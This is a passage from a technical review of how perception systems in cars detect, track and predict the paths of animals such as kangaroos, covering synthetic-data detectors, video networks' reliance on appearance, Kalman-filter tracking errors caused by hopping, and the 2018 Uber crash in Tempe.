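One study compared a network with 13 convolution layers, a network with five, and an older method that uses hand-designed image features. It tested them on 5,000 synthetic images and more than 250 real ones recorded at night in an urban setting. The table gives the average precision (AP) scores as percentages.

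| Method | Synthetic, all views | Side | Front | Back | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper network | 92.1 | 92.5 | 81.6 | 72.2 | 86.2 |
| Shallower network | 89.3 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 | 54.7 |
| Hand-designed features | 54.5 | 81.1 | 59.8 | 76.6 | 20.0 |

The deeper network did well on real kangaroos after training only on simulated ones, so synthetic images can make up for some of the missing data. But the two networks scored less than 3 points apart on synthetic images and more than 31 points apart on real ones, so the synthetic scores were a poor guide to real performance. Anyone with only the synthetic test might have chosen the shallower network because it ran almost twice as fast.

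The real test was also easier than a highway because the distances were shorter. Saleh and colleagues recorded it with a Microsoft Kinect, a games-console sensor that measures depth over only a few metres, while a car at 100 km/h has to recognise the animal from much farther away.

In *Computer Vision for a Camel-Vehicle Collision Mitigation System*, AlNujaidi and AlHabib (2023) collected 250 pictures from the web of camels in deserts, in captivity and on highways. They used these pictures to fine-tune four detectors trained on COCO, which has no camel label. The best, CenterNet, reached an average precision (AP) of 83.4% when the predicted and true boxes had to share at least half their combined area, but 58% when averaged over stricter overlap requirements. It often found the camel without placing the box precisely.

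Even the 83.4% is hard to interpret, because the study doesn't say whether the training and test pictures were kept separate. Each detector trained for 10,000 steps, and with only 250 pictures it would have seen each one at least 40 times, enough to memorise many of them. If some of those pictures were also in the test, the score partly measures memorisation.

A detector that scores well on test pictures kept properly separate from its training pictures can find the species in images like those it learned from. The Deakin team tested on separate simulated scenes with new backgrounds, but the kangaroos' movements came from the same motion-capture recordings used in training. Their score doesn't measure how the detector would respond to a wallaby or an emu.

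The results also don't measure how often the detector would report a kangaroo on an empty road, since every synthetic image contained at least one. If it did so in one frame out of 10,000, the deeper network, which processes nine frames a second, would produce about three false alarms an hour unless later software filtered them out. Drivers would not tolerate a car that braked unnecessarily that often.

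### Changes of pose within a species

A detector may recognise a kangaroo from the side and miss the same animal from behind. This is a distribution shift within one species, and counting labelled kangaroos won't reveal it. The same is true of the changes of shape that Pickett described.

In the Deakin results, the shallower network's overall score of 89.3% hides its weakness on front and back views, where it scored below 60%. This suggests that side views made up most of the test. If the three views had counted equally, its average would have been about 68%. The team emphasised hopping most when generating the images but didn't report separate scores for hopping, standing and walking, so we don't know whether the detector was worse at recognising kangaroos in mid-air.

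An animal crossing the road is usually side-on to the car, so side views are a sensible place to start. Volvo's promise for the S90 covered only that view, and Gupta and colleagues criticised an earlier moose detector for the same restriction. But a kangaroo may hop along the road ahead of the car, showing its back, or turn towards the headlights. To find gaps in the poses covered, developers would need to count and score their examples by pose as well as by species. Video might help with difficult poses if the network can use the animal's movement as well as its shape.

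### COOOL: hazards outside the label list

*COOOL* ("Challenge Of Out-Of-Label"; AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of more than 200 dashcam videos of hazards that standard label lists leave out, including kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke. The videos carry over 100,000 vehicle annotations and 40,000 animal annotations, but the number of individual animals is far lower because annotators marked each object again in every frame.

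Entrants had to determine when the driver began to react, which object was the hazard, and what it was called. The organisers supplied the boxes around the objects, so the contest did not test whether a system could find an animal. A detector that classified every kangaroo as background would fail on the road, but the contest would not reveal that failure.

*Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (Picek, Čermák and Hanzl, 2024) describes the work of a team that came second out of 32. To find when the driver reacted, the team looked for sudden changes in the total size of the boxes and in the motion of pixels across the image. This method scored 0.821 out of 1 on the hidden test set, compared with 0.584 for the organisers' simple baseline. But assuming that the driver had reacted from the first frame would have scored 0.688.

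The method treated an object as dangerous if an image classifier did not class it as ordinary traffic, and discarded objects that moved less than their own width or height. This raised the score to 0.570, compared with 0.221 for choosing the object nearest the centre of the picture.

The classifier often mislabelled objects. A version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, labelled pedestrians as "bulletproof vests". The version the team adopted often labelled small vehicles as tanks or clouds, especially at night, so they added both words to the list of ordinary traffic. The method could therefore detect a hazard without labelling it correctly, but it could also dismiss a hazard that looked like a cloud.

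To name each object, the team gave its five largest pictures to Molmo, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and kept five words from the answers. This scored 0.162, against 0.009 for the baseline. The score covered every kind of hazard, not just animals, and also depended on choosing the right object and matching the organisers' word for it, so it does not mean that Molmo recognised 16% of the animals. However, the team used the largest views in each video, which a car would often get only when it was already close.

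The wording of the prompt may also have mattered. The more successful prompt asked for likely labels and mentioned "various animals on the road". Another, which scored 0.069, asked for a short description of the hazard and didn't mention animals. Because the prompts also asked for different forms of answer, we can't attribute the whole gap to the mention of animals. Carmakers could include such a hint only for dangers they had already thought of.

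The follow-up contest put more weight on description. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) combined COOOL with two other collections into a set of about 700 videos for a workshop in Honolulu in October 2025. Entrants had to decide whether there was a hazard or accident, estimate the time until it happened, identify its type and who was involved, and judge the severity of any crash. A vision-language model would then turn these answers into a written report. Such reports are useful for sorting recorded footage, but a good report written afterwards does not show that a car could have recognised the animal in time to brake.

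### Naming animals without a fixed list

An open-vocabulary detector replaces the fixed list of classes with words that the user can change. One part of the network converts each region of the image into a set of numbers, and another does the same for a word or phrase. Training on images paired with text makes these numbers similar when the region and the words match. An engineer can then add "wombat" by typing the word, without collecting and labelling images of wombats. A vision-language model can also generate a name that nobody has supplied.

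These methods have largely solved the problem of having no label for a kangaroo. The web has plenty of kangaroo photographs, and current models can usually name the animal when the photograph is clear. The models of 2025 and 2026 are also much stronger than the one Picek and colleagues used, so the 2024 score is a poor guide to their ability. It is less certain how much better they are at naming animals in dashcam video. In *2COOOL*, AlShami and colleagues argued that broadly trained models may recognise unlisted hazards with little extra work, but they gave no success rates for animals.

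Distant animals remain hard to recognise because the image contains less information about them. A car braking hard from 100 km/h on a dry road needs about 55 m to stop, even if it starts braking without delay. At that distance, a 1.5 m kangaroo is only 27 pixels tall in the image from the example camera, and a 0.9 m wallaby is only 16. More than 10,000 of COOOL's annotations are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, and Picek and colleagues found that poor image quality particularly affected naming. A camera with twice as many pixels across the same view would double the animal's height in pixels.

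Cameras need a longer exposure in the dark, which blurs moving animals. If a kangaroo crosses the road at 11 m/s and the exposure lasts a thirtieth of a second, the animal moves 37 cm in that time. At 40 m, this blurs its image by 9 pixels, more than a third of the length of a 1 m kangaroo. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but gives a darker, noisier image.

Large models can also be slow. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 m in one second, so a model that takes that long to identify an animal may be too slow to control the brakes, even if it works well on recorded footage.

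## Whether video models recognise movement or only appearance

The detectors described so far work mostly on single pictures, but a car's camera provides continuous video. A kangaroo's hop could make it easier to recognise in video, because little else on a road moves that way, or harder, if the network has learned to associate animals with walking. Either effect depends on the network using movement, and experiments suggest that many video networks barely use it.

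### What people see in a few moving dots

In 1973 the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson showed people films in which only a few bright points on an actor's joints were visible. Psychologists now call such films point-light displays. A single frame looks like scattered dots, but when the film runs, viewers see a person walking.

Part of the explanation is common fate, the principle that things moving together appear to belong together. It also explains why a camouflaged animal becomes much easier to see once it moves.

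People can recognise actions from very little visual information. Han, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, tested 88 people on point-light videos of ten human actions. Viewers did about as well with five dots as with six. When the researchers cut the six-dot videos to three frames, people were right more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. People could also recognise actions when each dot jumped to a random place along the limb in every frame, so that no dot followed the limb's real movement. They presumably relied on the sequence of postures. Human vision therefore seems to use both the motion of individual points and the way the body's shape changes over time.

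### How a video network can ignore movement

A video network takes a series of frames and produces a label, such as "push-ups". Some networks use filters that cover several frames as well as a patch of the picture, so a filter can respond to a moving edge. Two-stream networks process the pictures in one half and optical flow in the other. Optical flow is an estimate of how far and in which direction each pixel has moved between frames.

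These designs can all represent movement, but training rewards only correct labels. If every clip of swimming shows a pool, the network can learn to recognise the pool. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) calls this reliance on unmoving cues "static bias", or "background bias" when the cues come from the surroundings. Developers can reduce background bias by pasting the actors onto other backgrounds during training. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2022) points out that this does not remove static cues in the foreground. For an animal, these would include its coat and its posture in a single frame.

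In *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022) measured how well a network can recognise actions from appearance alone. They used UCF101, a collection of 13,320 clips showing 101 human actions. A network that saw only one frame of each clip chose the right action 65.6% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. They then picked five body movements that this network often confused: swings, lunges, push-ups, pull-ups and jumping jacks. Even on these, a single-frame network scored 74.2%, compared with 20% for guessing. A high score on ordinary video is therefore weak evidence that a network has compared one frame with the next.

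### Removing the appearance

To test movement alone, Ilic and colleagues estimated the optical flow in each real clip and used it to animate a frame of random coloured noise. Every frame of the result looks like noise, but the original movement is visible when the video plays. The single-frame network scored 1.1% on these videos, which confirms that the individual frames contained no useful information.

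The team trained and tested eleven video networks on both versions of UCF101. Most scored between 23 and 47 percentage points lower on the noise videos. X3D-M, one of the best on real video, fell from 81.5% to 58.2%. An I3D network given optical flow as input lost only about 10 points, but it had started at 54.5%. On the five selected actions, ten people averaged 98.9% on real clips and 89.8% on noise, while X3D-M scored 98.8% and 71.5%. The researchers then built E2S-X3D, a two-stream network that uses optical flow in one stream. It scored 99.4% and 90.8%, matching people on both versions.

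In that experiment, both the people and the networks had trained on noise videos. A car's network would have no such training for an unfamiliar kind of input. Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, ran the harder test, using the same five actions but training only on real clips. They added a second set of videos made from 500 moving dots, each of which reappeared elsewhere after eight frames. This flicker makes the actor harder to separate from the background. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 20%.

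| Viewer or network | Real clips | Moving noise | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 people | 98.9 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| MViTv2 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| SlowFast | 90.9 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| DINOv3, averaged over frames | 80.7 | 24.1 | 20.3 |
| E2S-X3D | 99.7 | 52.4 | 42.1 |
| CG2-X3D, picture half only | 95.5 | 24.9 | 19.7 |
| CG2-X3D, optical-flow half only | 76.9 | 67.6 | 60.9 |
| CG2-X3D, both halves | 94.8 | 68.4 | 64.3 |

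MViTv2 labelled every real clip correctly but was close to chance when appearance was removed. The DINOv3 system averaged the features of separate frames, which discards their order, and still scored 80.7% on real clips.

CG2-X3D, Kumar and Giese's own two-stream network, has a "coherence gate" that reduces the weight of motion wherever neighbouring points move in different directions. Without the gate, its score on the dot videos fell from 64.3% to 33.5%. Even with the gate, the network did worse than people, though people had a small advantage because they had just watched the normal versions of the clips used to make the noise and dot videos.

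A low score on noise after training on real clips does not prove that a network ignores movement in ordinary video. The noise is a distribution shift and may disrupt the network's early layers before they can detect motion. Ilic and colleagues' results partly address this objection, since most of their networks did much worse on noise even after training on it.

Point-light displays give a similar result. Han and colleagues trained six standard video networks on real clips of 60 actions and tested them on six moving dots. They scored between 2.0% and 6.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The team's own network, which compares image patches across frames and uses only their motion, scored 20.4%. On an easier set of ten actions, it scored 69.0% with six dots and 96.5% on real video.

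Training on video brings networks slightly closer to animal vision. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) compared networks with recordings from 131 sites in the visual cortex of two monkeys watching very short videos. Networks trained on video predicted the later part of the neural response modestly better than networks trained on still pictures.

### Vision-language models and biological motion

Vision-language models did poorly in 2025 on tests that isolated movement, although they learn from far more varied material and so might have picked up more about it. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, made point-light videos from motion-capture recordings and asked six models to choose among three descriptions. On 158 videos of a single person, the models' scores ranged from 29.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 41.1%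 for Claude Opus 4.1, with GPT-5 at 40.5%. Guessing on that many videos would usually score between 26% and 41%, so only Claude Opus 4.1 falls outside the range, and only just. Two people averaged 93.3%.

The models received eight consecutive frames from the middle of each video, or about a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second. That may be too short to show what somebody is doing, so the low scores may partly reflect how the researchers fed video to the models. *Time Blindness* (2025) used patterns that appear only when frames are combined over time. People recognised 98% of them, and every model tested scored 0%.

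Some of the difficulty is in recognising a body at all. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) tests models on a single still frame of a point-light figure. Gemini 2.0 described an upright figure as a constellation. Later versions recognised the body, but tilting the picture by 20 degrees disrupted all the models shown, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may do better.

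### Finding a moving shape in random dots

Before a network can recognise how an animal moves, it has to separate the animal from the background. *Object segmentation from common fate* (Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge, 2024) tested whether networks can do this from movement alone.

The study generated 901 training videos and 100 test videos, each with one object moving in front of a moving background. For each of 40 ready-made optical-flow models, it trained a second network to mark the moving object from the estimated flow. It then replaced the test videos with random dots that moved in the same way. The score is the percentage overlap between the predicted and true shapes, calculated as for detection boxes. For models that came in several versions, the table shows the one that did best on the original videos.

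| Motion estimator | Original videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| FlowFormer++ | 90.8 | 9.2 |
| GMA | 89.5 | 5.4 |
| RAFT | 88.6 | 13.2 |
| GMFlow | 88.5 | 38.1 |
| FlowNet2 SD | 82.8 | 37.7 |
| Motion-energy model | 75.9 | 60.0 |

The last row shows a motion-energy model that Simoncelli and Heeger published in 1998 to explain how neurons in a motion-sensitive part of the brain respond. Optical-flow networks usually extract complex features from two frames and match them. If the features depend on familiar textures, the networks may fail on dots. The motion-energy model treats the video as a block, with time as the third dimension. A moving point traces a slanted line through the block, and the slant gives its speed and direction. The model's filters respond to these slants directly in the pixels, whatever the texture.

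The team also compared the models with 12 people. Each person watched a shape made of dots move for one second, then chose between two shapes. People beat every optical-flow model, but the motion-energy model did about as well as the best participants.

When Tangemann and colleagues adjusted two layers of the motion-energy model on the training videos, its score rose from 75.9 to 80.4 on original videos but fell from 60.0 to 46.8 on dots. When they trained all its layers from scratch, it scored 2.7 on dots. The design could handle unfamiliar textures, but training on ordinary-looking videos did not produce a model that could.

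Separating a moving object from its background is only part of recognising movement. Kumar and Giese put a motion-energy model into a two-stream action classifier. The classifier scored 66.8% on moving noise but 24.5% on moving dots, which is close to chance.

### Animals left out of the training data

The experiments above used human actions or artificial objects. Two large collections of animal videos include tests on combinations that were missing from training.

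Ng, Ong and colleagues (2022) collected 50 hours of clips for *Animal Kingdom*, covering 850 species and 140 actions. In one experiment, they trained networks on birds, fishes, frogs and snakes, then tested them on lizards, primates, spiders, waterfowl, and grasshoppers and their relatives. The networks had to choose among six broad actions: moving, eating, attending, swimming, sensing and keeping still.

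Accuracy ranged from 27.3% to 39.7% across methods. The network with the lowest score used only features shared by all the training animals. The network with the highest score also had a separate set of features for each training group, and combined them according to how closely the new animal resembled each group. Ng and colleagues did not report accuracy for the same six actions on familiar animals, so the size of the drop is unknown.

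The test also changed the animals' appearance and movement at the same time: a grasshopper differs from a frog in its body as well as in how it jumps. Because the label "moving" covered every kind of locomotion, a correct answer would not show that the network had recognised a jump.

*Animal Kingdom* contains a clearer comparison for posture. Ng and colleagues trained networks to locate 23 points on an animal's body, such as its knees and parts of its tail. When every species appeared in training, one network placed 66.1% of the points correctly. When the team left 12 groups of animals, including felines and turtles, out of training and tested on those, accuracy was 39.3%. The network saw single images, so unfamiliar movement cannot explain the drop of nearly 27 percentage points. Unfamiliar bodies and postures could explain it, but the two tests used different animals and one may have been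 harder.

*MammalNet* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) contains 539 hours of video covering 173 categories of mammal and 12 behaviours, such as hunting, grooming and sleeping. Its training data leaves out particular pairings of animal and behaviour instead of whole species. For example, a network might be trained on tigers eating and lions hunting, then tested on tigers hunting.

The table gives the behaviour scores of their best network, MViTv2, as percentages. The middle column averages over the 12 behaviours, so rare ones count as much as common ones.

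| Test | Average over behaviours | All clips |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairings | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Pairings absent from training | 18.1 | 26.2 |
| One example of each pairing added | 22.5 | 28.9 |
| Five examples added | 26.0 | 31.7 |

The average score roughly halved, even though the network had seen the behaviour in other animals. Its average accuracy at naming the animal also fell, from 32.5% to 20.7%. One explanation is static bias, meaning the network may have learned which behaviours go with which animals and settings. Another is that a tiger's hunt looks different from a lion's. The familiar and unfamiliar tests also used different clips, so the pairings missing from training may not account for the whole fall.

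Neither collection can show whether unfamiliar appearance or unfamiliar movement did more harm. Wildlife research has begun to examine the background separately, for example in *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues, 2025).

### What this means for a hopping animal

If a car's recognition network depends on appearance as heavily as these video networks do, a strange gait alone should not make it miss an animal it otherwise recognises. Any difficulty with a hopping animal would come from its postures, such as legs folded under the body in mid-air. Developers could then improve recognition with more pictures of those postures, and might not need more video of hopping.

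Relying on appearance is a bigger problem at dusk or at long range, when the animal is a small, dark patch. Movement may then be the best remaining clue, but most of the networks tested use it poorly. A system that does use gait, as Volvo's pedestrian detection did, could miss an animal because it hops.

A system also needs enough frames to capture the hop. The red kangaroos measured earlier took 0.46 seconds per hop. According to Kadambi and colleagues, vision-language models typically take between 4 and 16 frames from a video. Sixteen frames spread evenly over ten seconds are about 0.6 seconds apart, which is longer than a whole hop, so each frame could show the kangaroo at any stage of a hop and the model would have little chance of detecting the rhythm. A car's own software can process frames much more often.

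The car's motion makes the task harder too. From a moving car, the road and trees also shift across the image, so the animal's movement stands out only where it differs from theirs. Tangemann and colleagues included moving backgrounds, but with only one object at a time. In Ilic and colleagues' experiment, the noise videos that people most often got wrong typically contained sudden, fast camera movement.

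None of these studies tested recognition of a hopping animal from a moving car, or compared the same animal walking and hopping. Computer animation would make that second comparison possible, as the Deakin team has already transferred recorded kangaroo movements to a three-dimensional model. Researchers could give a cow's body a kangaroo's hop and a kangaroo's body a cow's walk, keeping the light, distance and background the same. If a network recognised the walking kangaroo but missed the hopping cow, the cause would be the movement or the postures that come with it. Testing the network on single frames from the same videos would help separate the two causes.

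## Tracking an animal and predicting its path

A car bases its decision to brake on a track rather than a single measurement, because any one measurement may be wrong. The software that maintains the track, called the tracker, might therefore keep the false range produced by a hop from affecting that decision. Whether it does depends on its motion model and on how far a measurement can differ from the prediction before the tracker discards it.

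### One tracking cycle

Most leading trackers still use the Kalman filter, a method from 1960, because it is simple and fast, according to *Beyond the Survey* (2026), a comparison of tracking methods. Its simplest version follows one object along one line. Let Z be the range, v the closing speed and Δt the time between measurements. If the closing speed stays constant, the predicted range is

Z′ = Z − vΔt

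The filter also keeps a variance P for the predicted range, which measures how uncertain it is. P grows with each prediction, because a small error in speed becomes an error in position and because the animal may speed up or slow down. The sensor's measurement M has its own variance, R. The tracker calculates the difference e = M − Z′ and compares it with the uncertainty expected from both sources:

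number of standard deviations = |e| / √(P + R)

The acceptance gate is a limit on this number, often about 3. If errors follow a bell curve, 99.7% of sound measurements pass. When a measurement passes, the filter moves the range and the speed part of the way towards it:

Z = Z′ + Ke, with K = P/(P + R)

v = v′ − Le

Here v′ is the previous closing speed. The gain K is close to 1 when the prediction is poor and close to 0 when the sensor is poor. The gain L depends on how strongly errors in range and speed are correlated. If the measurement fails, the tracker keeps the prediction until the next measurement.

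In the earlier example, a kangaroo is 40 m away and the gap is closing at 25 m/s. After 0.2 seconds the filter correctly predicts a range of 35 m. But the kangaroo's feet are now half a metre off the road, so the camera's range estimate is 57 m. If the combined standard deviation is 3 m, the measurement is 7.3 standard deviations from the prediction, and a gate of 3 standard deviations accepts only ranges between 26 and 44 m. The tracker therefore rejects the measurement and keeps the prediction.

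One rejection does no harm, but a hop can cause several in a row. At 30 measurements a second, the camera measures a kangaroo about eight times while it is airborne for 0.27 seconds. If most of those measurements fail the gate and the tracker deletes a track after five failures, it may delete this one before the animal lands. The next detection starts a new track with no record of past movement, and estimating the animal's speed takes at least one more measurement. Some trackers also start a new track from a rejected measurement, which would make the car register a second, nonexistent kangaroo at 57 m.

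A tracker that waits longer before deleting a lost track would keep the animal's track through the hop. *ARC-SORT* (Adari, 2026) describes one that waits 30 frames, which is one second at 30 frames a second, or about two hops. It would still delete the track of a cat that stayed under a stopped car for longer than that. Waiting longer also has a drawback, because the tracker keeps extending the old path even if the animal has turned.

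Widening the gate to 8 deviations would keep the track, but the filter would also accept the false range. Suppose that P is 4 and R is 5, so K is 0.44, and that L is also 0.44 per second. The filter then estimates that the kangaroo is 44.8 m away and closing at 15.2 m/s, which gives 2.9 seconds until impact instead of the true 1.4. When the kangaroo lands 0.2 seconds later, the camera correctly reports 30 m. With the same gains, the filter's estimate drops only to 36.5 m, so it is still 6.5 m too far after the landing.

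The tight gate doesn't remove the problem either, because smaller errors pass through it. With the camera 1.3 m above the road, the false range exceeds 44 m only when the feet are at least about 27 cm off the ground. A lift of 20 cm gives a false range of 41.4 m, which the tracker accepts.

### Running several motion models at once

Animals stop, turn and accelerate, which a constant-velocity model predicts badly. An interacting multiple model filter runs several Kalman filters in parallel, each with a different motion model. After each measurement, it raises the probability of the models that predicted well, then averages all the models' estimates, weighted by probability. If their estimates differ, the combined uncertainty grows and the tracker searches a larger area.

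The filter in Adari's tracker uses three motion models: constant velocity, constant acceleration and a steady turn. On SportsMOT, a collection of sports broadcasts, this filter raised higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) by 3.06 points. HOTA is a score out of 100 that combines how well a tracker finds objects with how well it keeps each one's identity. The filter needed a modest amount of extra computation, and the whole tracker ran at about 205 frames a second on a laptop when given ready-made detections.

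Adari also compared ways of using the filter's uncertainty. With a fixed search area and no gate, the tracker scored 77.04. A conventional gate, set to pass 95% of valid measurements, reduced the score to 71.26, and even the loosest gate tested reduced it to 76.53. Enlarging the search area smoothly as uncertainty grew raised it to 77.97. So a hard gate rejected too many correct matches for athletes who change direction abruptly. Those matches involved real movement, but the kangaroo's jump to 57 m is a measurement error, which a more tolerant tracker is more likely to accept.

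Adding an acceleration model would not explain the false range. To move 22 m farther than predicted in 0.2 seconds, the kangaroo would need an acceleration of 1,100 m/s², more than 100 times that of gravity. A useful model would have to include the height of the feet and its effect on the camera's estimate, so that it could predict a reading of 57 m for a kangaroo 35 m away. Engineers would write such a model only if they already knew about the fault.

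The filter also has to change models quickly enough. Adari set the probability of keeping the same model from one frame to the next at 98%, which implies that each kind of motion lasts 50 frames on average. At 30 frames a second, a kangaroo makes more than three hops in that time, switching between air and ground with each one. A lower setting would allow faster switching but make the filter more likely to react to noise.

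### Dancers and animals in tracking tests

Researchers have tested trackers on irregular movement using videos of dancers and groups of animals. *DanceTrack* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021) contains 100 videos, mostly of group dancing. *AnimalTrack* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) contains 58 videos of ten kinds of animal, including deer, horses, geese and rabbits. Both teams compared their results with results on MOT17, a standard collection of pedestrian videos. The table shows HOTA scores for the same trackers.

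| Tracker | MOT17 pedestrians | DanceTrack | AnimalTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 63.1 | 47.7 | 40.1 |
| FairMOT | 59.3 | 39.7 | 30.6 |
| TransTrack | 54.1 | 45.5 | 45.4 |
| QDTrack | 53.9 | 54.2 | 47.0 |
| CenterTrack | 52.2 | 41.8 | 9.9 |

QDTrack's DanceTrack score comes from a version with a newer detector, so it can't be compared fairly with the other two columns. Zhang and colleagues attributed CenterTrack's sharp drop in performance to image features that did not suit animals.

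ByteTrack's detection score rose from 64.5 on the pedestrians in MOT17 to 71.0 on the dancers in DanceTrack, but its score for linking detections to the right person fell from 62.0 to 32.1. Sun and colleagues then had a tracker link perfect bounding boxes using only their overlap from one frame to the next. It scored 98.1 on MOT17 and 72.8 on DanceTrack.

With boxes from a real detector, this overlap method scored 44.7 on DanceTrack's validation videos. Adding a Kalman filter raised the score to 47.8, and a neural network trained to predict motion reached 51.6. Better motion prediction helped, but most of the difficulty remained. Dancers often wear matching clothes and cross in front of one another, so a tracker can confuse them even if it predicts their movement fairly well.

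The animal results are harder to attribute to movement because animals in a herd look alike and the detectors also struggled to find them. Faster R-CNN, the design the Deakin team used for kangaroos, reached an average precision of only 16.1% on AnimalTrack and 2.5% on deer. Geese were the hardest animals to track overall, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to their complex movement, since a goose may walk, swim and fly. Dolphins were harder to detect than geese but much easier to link from frame to frame, which supports that explanation.

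A lone kangaroo on a road has no similar animals nearby for the tracker to confuse it with. These trackers also follow boxes in the image, and a hop affects image tracking less than it affects range estimation. At 35 m, a half-metre rise moves the example kangaroo up by about 14 pixels, a third of its height in the image. Even if that happened between two frames, the old and new boxes would still have an intersection over union of about 0.5. The tracker could therefore keep the right identity while the car's range estimate was badly wrong, and HOTA would not show the error.

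### Where newer trackers stand

Some systems now track dancers almost as well as pedestrians. *Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) reports a HOTA of 66.9 on MOT17, which contains pedestrians, and 65.7 on DanceTrack, which contains dancers. *LiAM-SAM* (2026), which builds on a model that outlines objects and follows them through video, reaches 79.55 on DanceTrack. Most of its gain over a simpler tracker using the same kind of model came from better linking of objects across frames.

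Pedestrian tests still give developers little reason to improve motion prediction. When *SAMOFT* (2026) added better motion modelling to an existing tracker, OC-SORT, the score rose by 9.2 points on DanceTrack but by only 0.8 on MOT17, where people mostly walk in straight lines.

Unfamiliar animals are still difficult to track. *VastMAT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,947 videos covering 337 categories of animal. The best tracker, DiffMOT, scored 66.37 on categories it had trained on, but 52.90 when it was trained on 283 categories and tested on the other 54. The detector's average precision also fell, from 72.34% to 54.07%, so part of the drop came from failing to find the animals. The two tests used different videos, which may account for some of the difference.

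Li and colleagues found a weakness specific to movement. Many trackers link boxes by overlap, but the typical overlap was only 5% when an animal moved between half and one full box diagonal between compared frames. Movements of at least half a diagonal made up 1.3% of cases. Also using the distance between box centres raised another tracker's score, that of TrackTrack, from 52.61 to 53.92 on the unfamiliar animals. The gain was small, perhaps because such movements were rare and the tracker still depended on the detector.

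### When the predicted path depends on the label

After working out an object's position and speed, a driverless car has to predict where the object will go. Many systems base this prediction on the object's label, since a car usually follows its lane and a pedestrian may cross it. A fatal crash in 2018 showed how a label that keeps changing can ruin the prediction.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was a modified Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's driving system, with Volvo's automatic braking off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the system's data and reconstructed what it had recorded.

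| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
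| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal based on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary, so they did not count as obstacles unless they were already in the car's path.

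The system therefore had more than four seconds of measurements of a woman crossing the road, but never used them to predict that she would keep crossing. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it consistently labelled them as a pedestrian, but the NTSB's timeline contains no pedestrian label for her.

The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop. It limited braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 m to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact.

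The changing label was one of several causes. The system was designed to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking, to guard against false alarms. It then began slowing the car only gradually, because hard braking could no longer prevent the collision. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television programme on a phone. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

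The victim was a person, but the same failure could happen with any object whose label keeps changing, and an animal missing from the label list is a likely candidate. A detector might label a kangaroo a pedestrian when it is upright, a bicycle when it is stretched out and "other" in between. If the label changed at take-off and landing, Uber's software would never have had more than about a quarter of a second of movement to predict from.

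A steady label of "other" would hardly be better if the car ignores an animal with that label until it enters the lane. A kangaroo moving at 11 m/s crosses a 3.5 m lane in about 0.3 seconds, so the car would have almost no time to respond.

Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes. A system can also predict an object's path from its movement, without a detailed label. Gupta and colleagues built a dashcam system that recorded the centre of each detected animal from frame to frame and issued an alert if the animal was nearby and heading towards the lane. The system used the same rule for every species, but its detector had to recognise the animal first.

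### Learned path predictors

Many newer systems replace hand-written goals with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The network typically predicts several possible paths from a map and a few seconds of past positions. It can learn that cars slow down before a turn without an engineer writing that rule, but what it learns depends on the traffic in its training data.

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested four such networks on unfamiliar traffic. They used about 45,000 recorded scenes from Waymo and withheld certain kinds of scene from training. The main error measure was the distance between the true final position and the closest of six predicted ones.

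When the team split the scenes at random, this error changed by about 1% or less between familiar and new scenes. When it withheld unusual road layouts, the error rose by 8% to 37%, depending on the network. Withholding the scenes most relevant to safety raised it by 8% to 21%. In those scenes, the networks also predicted paths that came within 25 cm of another road user's true path 21% to 45% more often.

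For braking, the size of a prediction error matters more than the percentage by which it grew. A simple network that used only the car's own past movement got 3% worse on the safety-relevant scenes, but its final error was 11.3 m. Wayformer, one of the four larger networks, got 11% worse, but its final error was only 2.4 m.

These shifts were mild compared with meeting a kangaroo, because the withheld scenes came from the same collection of road traffic. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, compared 24 datasets and found that predictors often fail outside the dataset they were trained on. The more similar two datasets were, the better a network trained on one tended to perform on the other. Developers could use such a comparison to anticipate prediction failures in a new country if they had recordings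 from its roads.

*Forecasting the Past* (2026) comes closer to novel dynamics. It removes left turns, right turns and high speeds from a predictor's training data, then tests whether software can flag these movements as unfamiliar, though all of them are still part of ordinary traffic.

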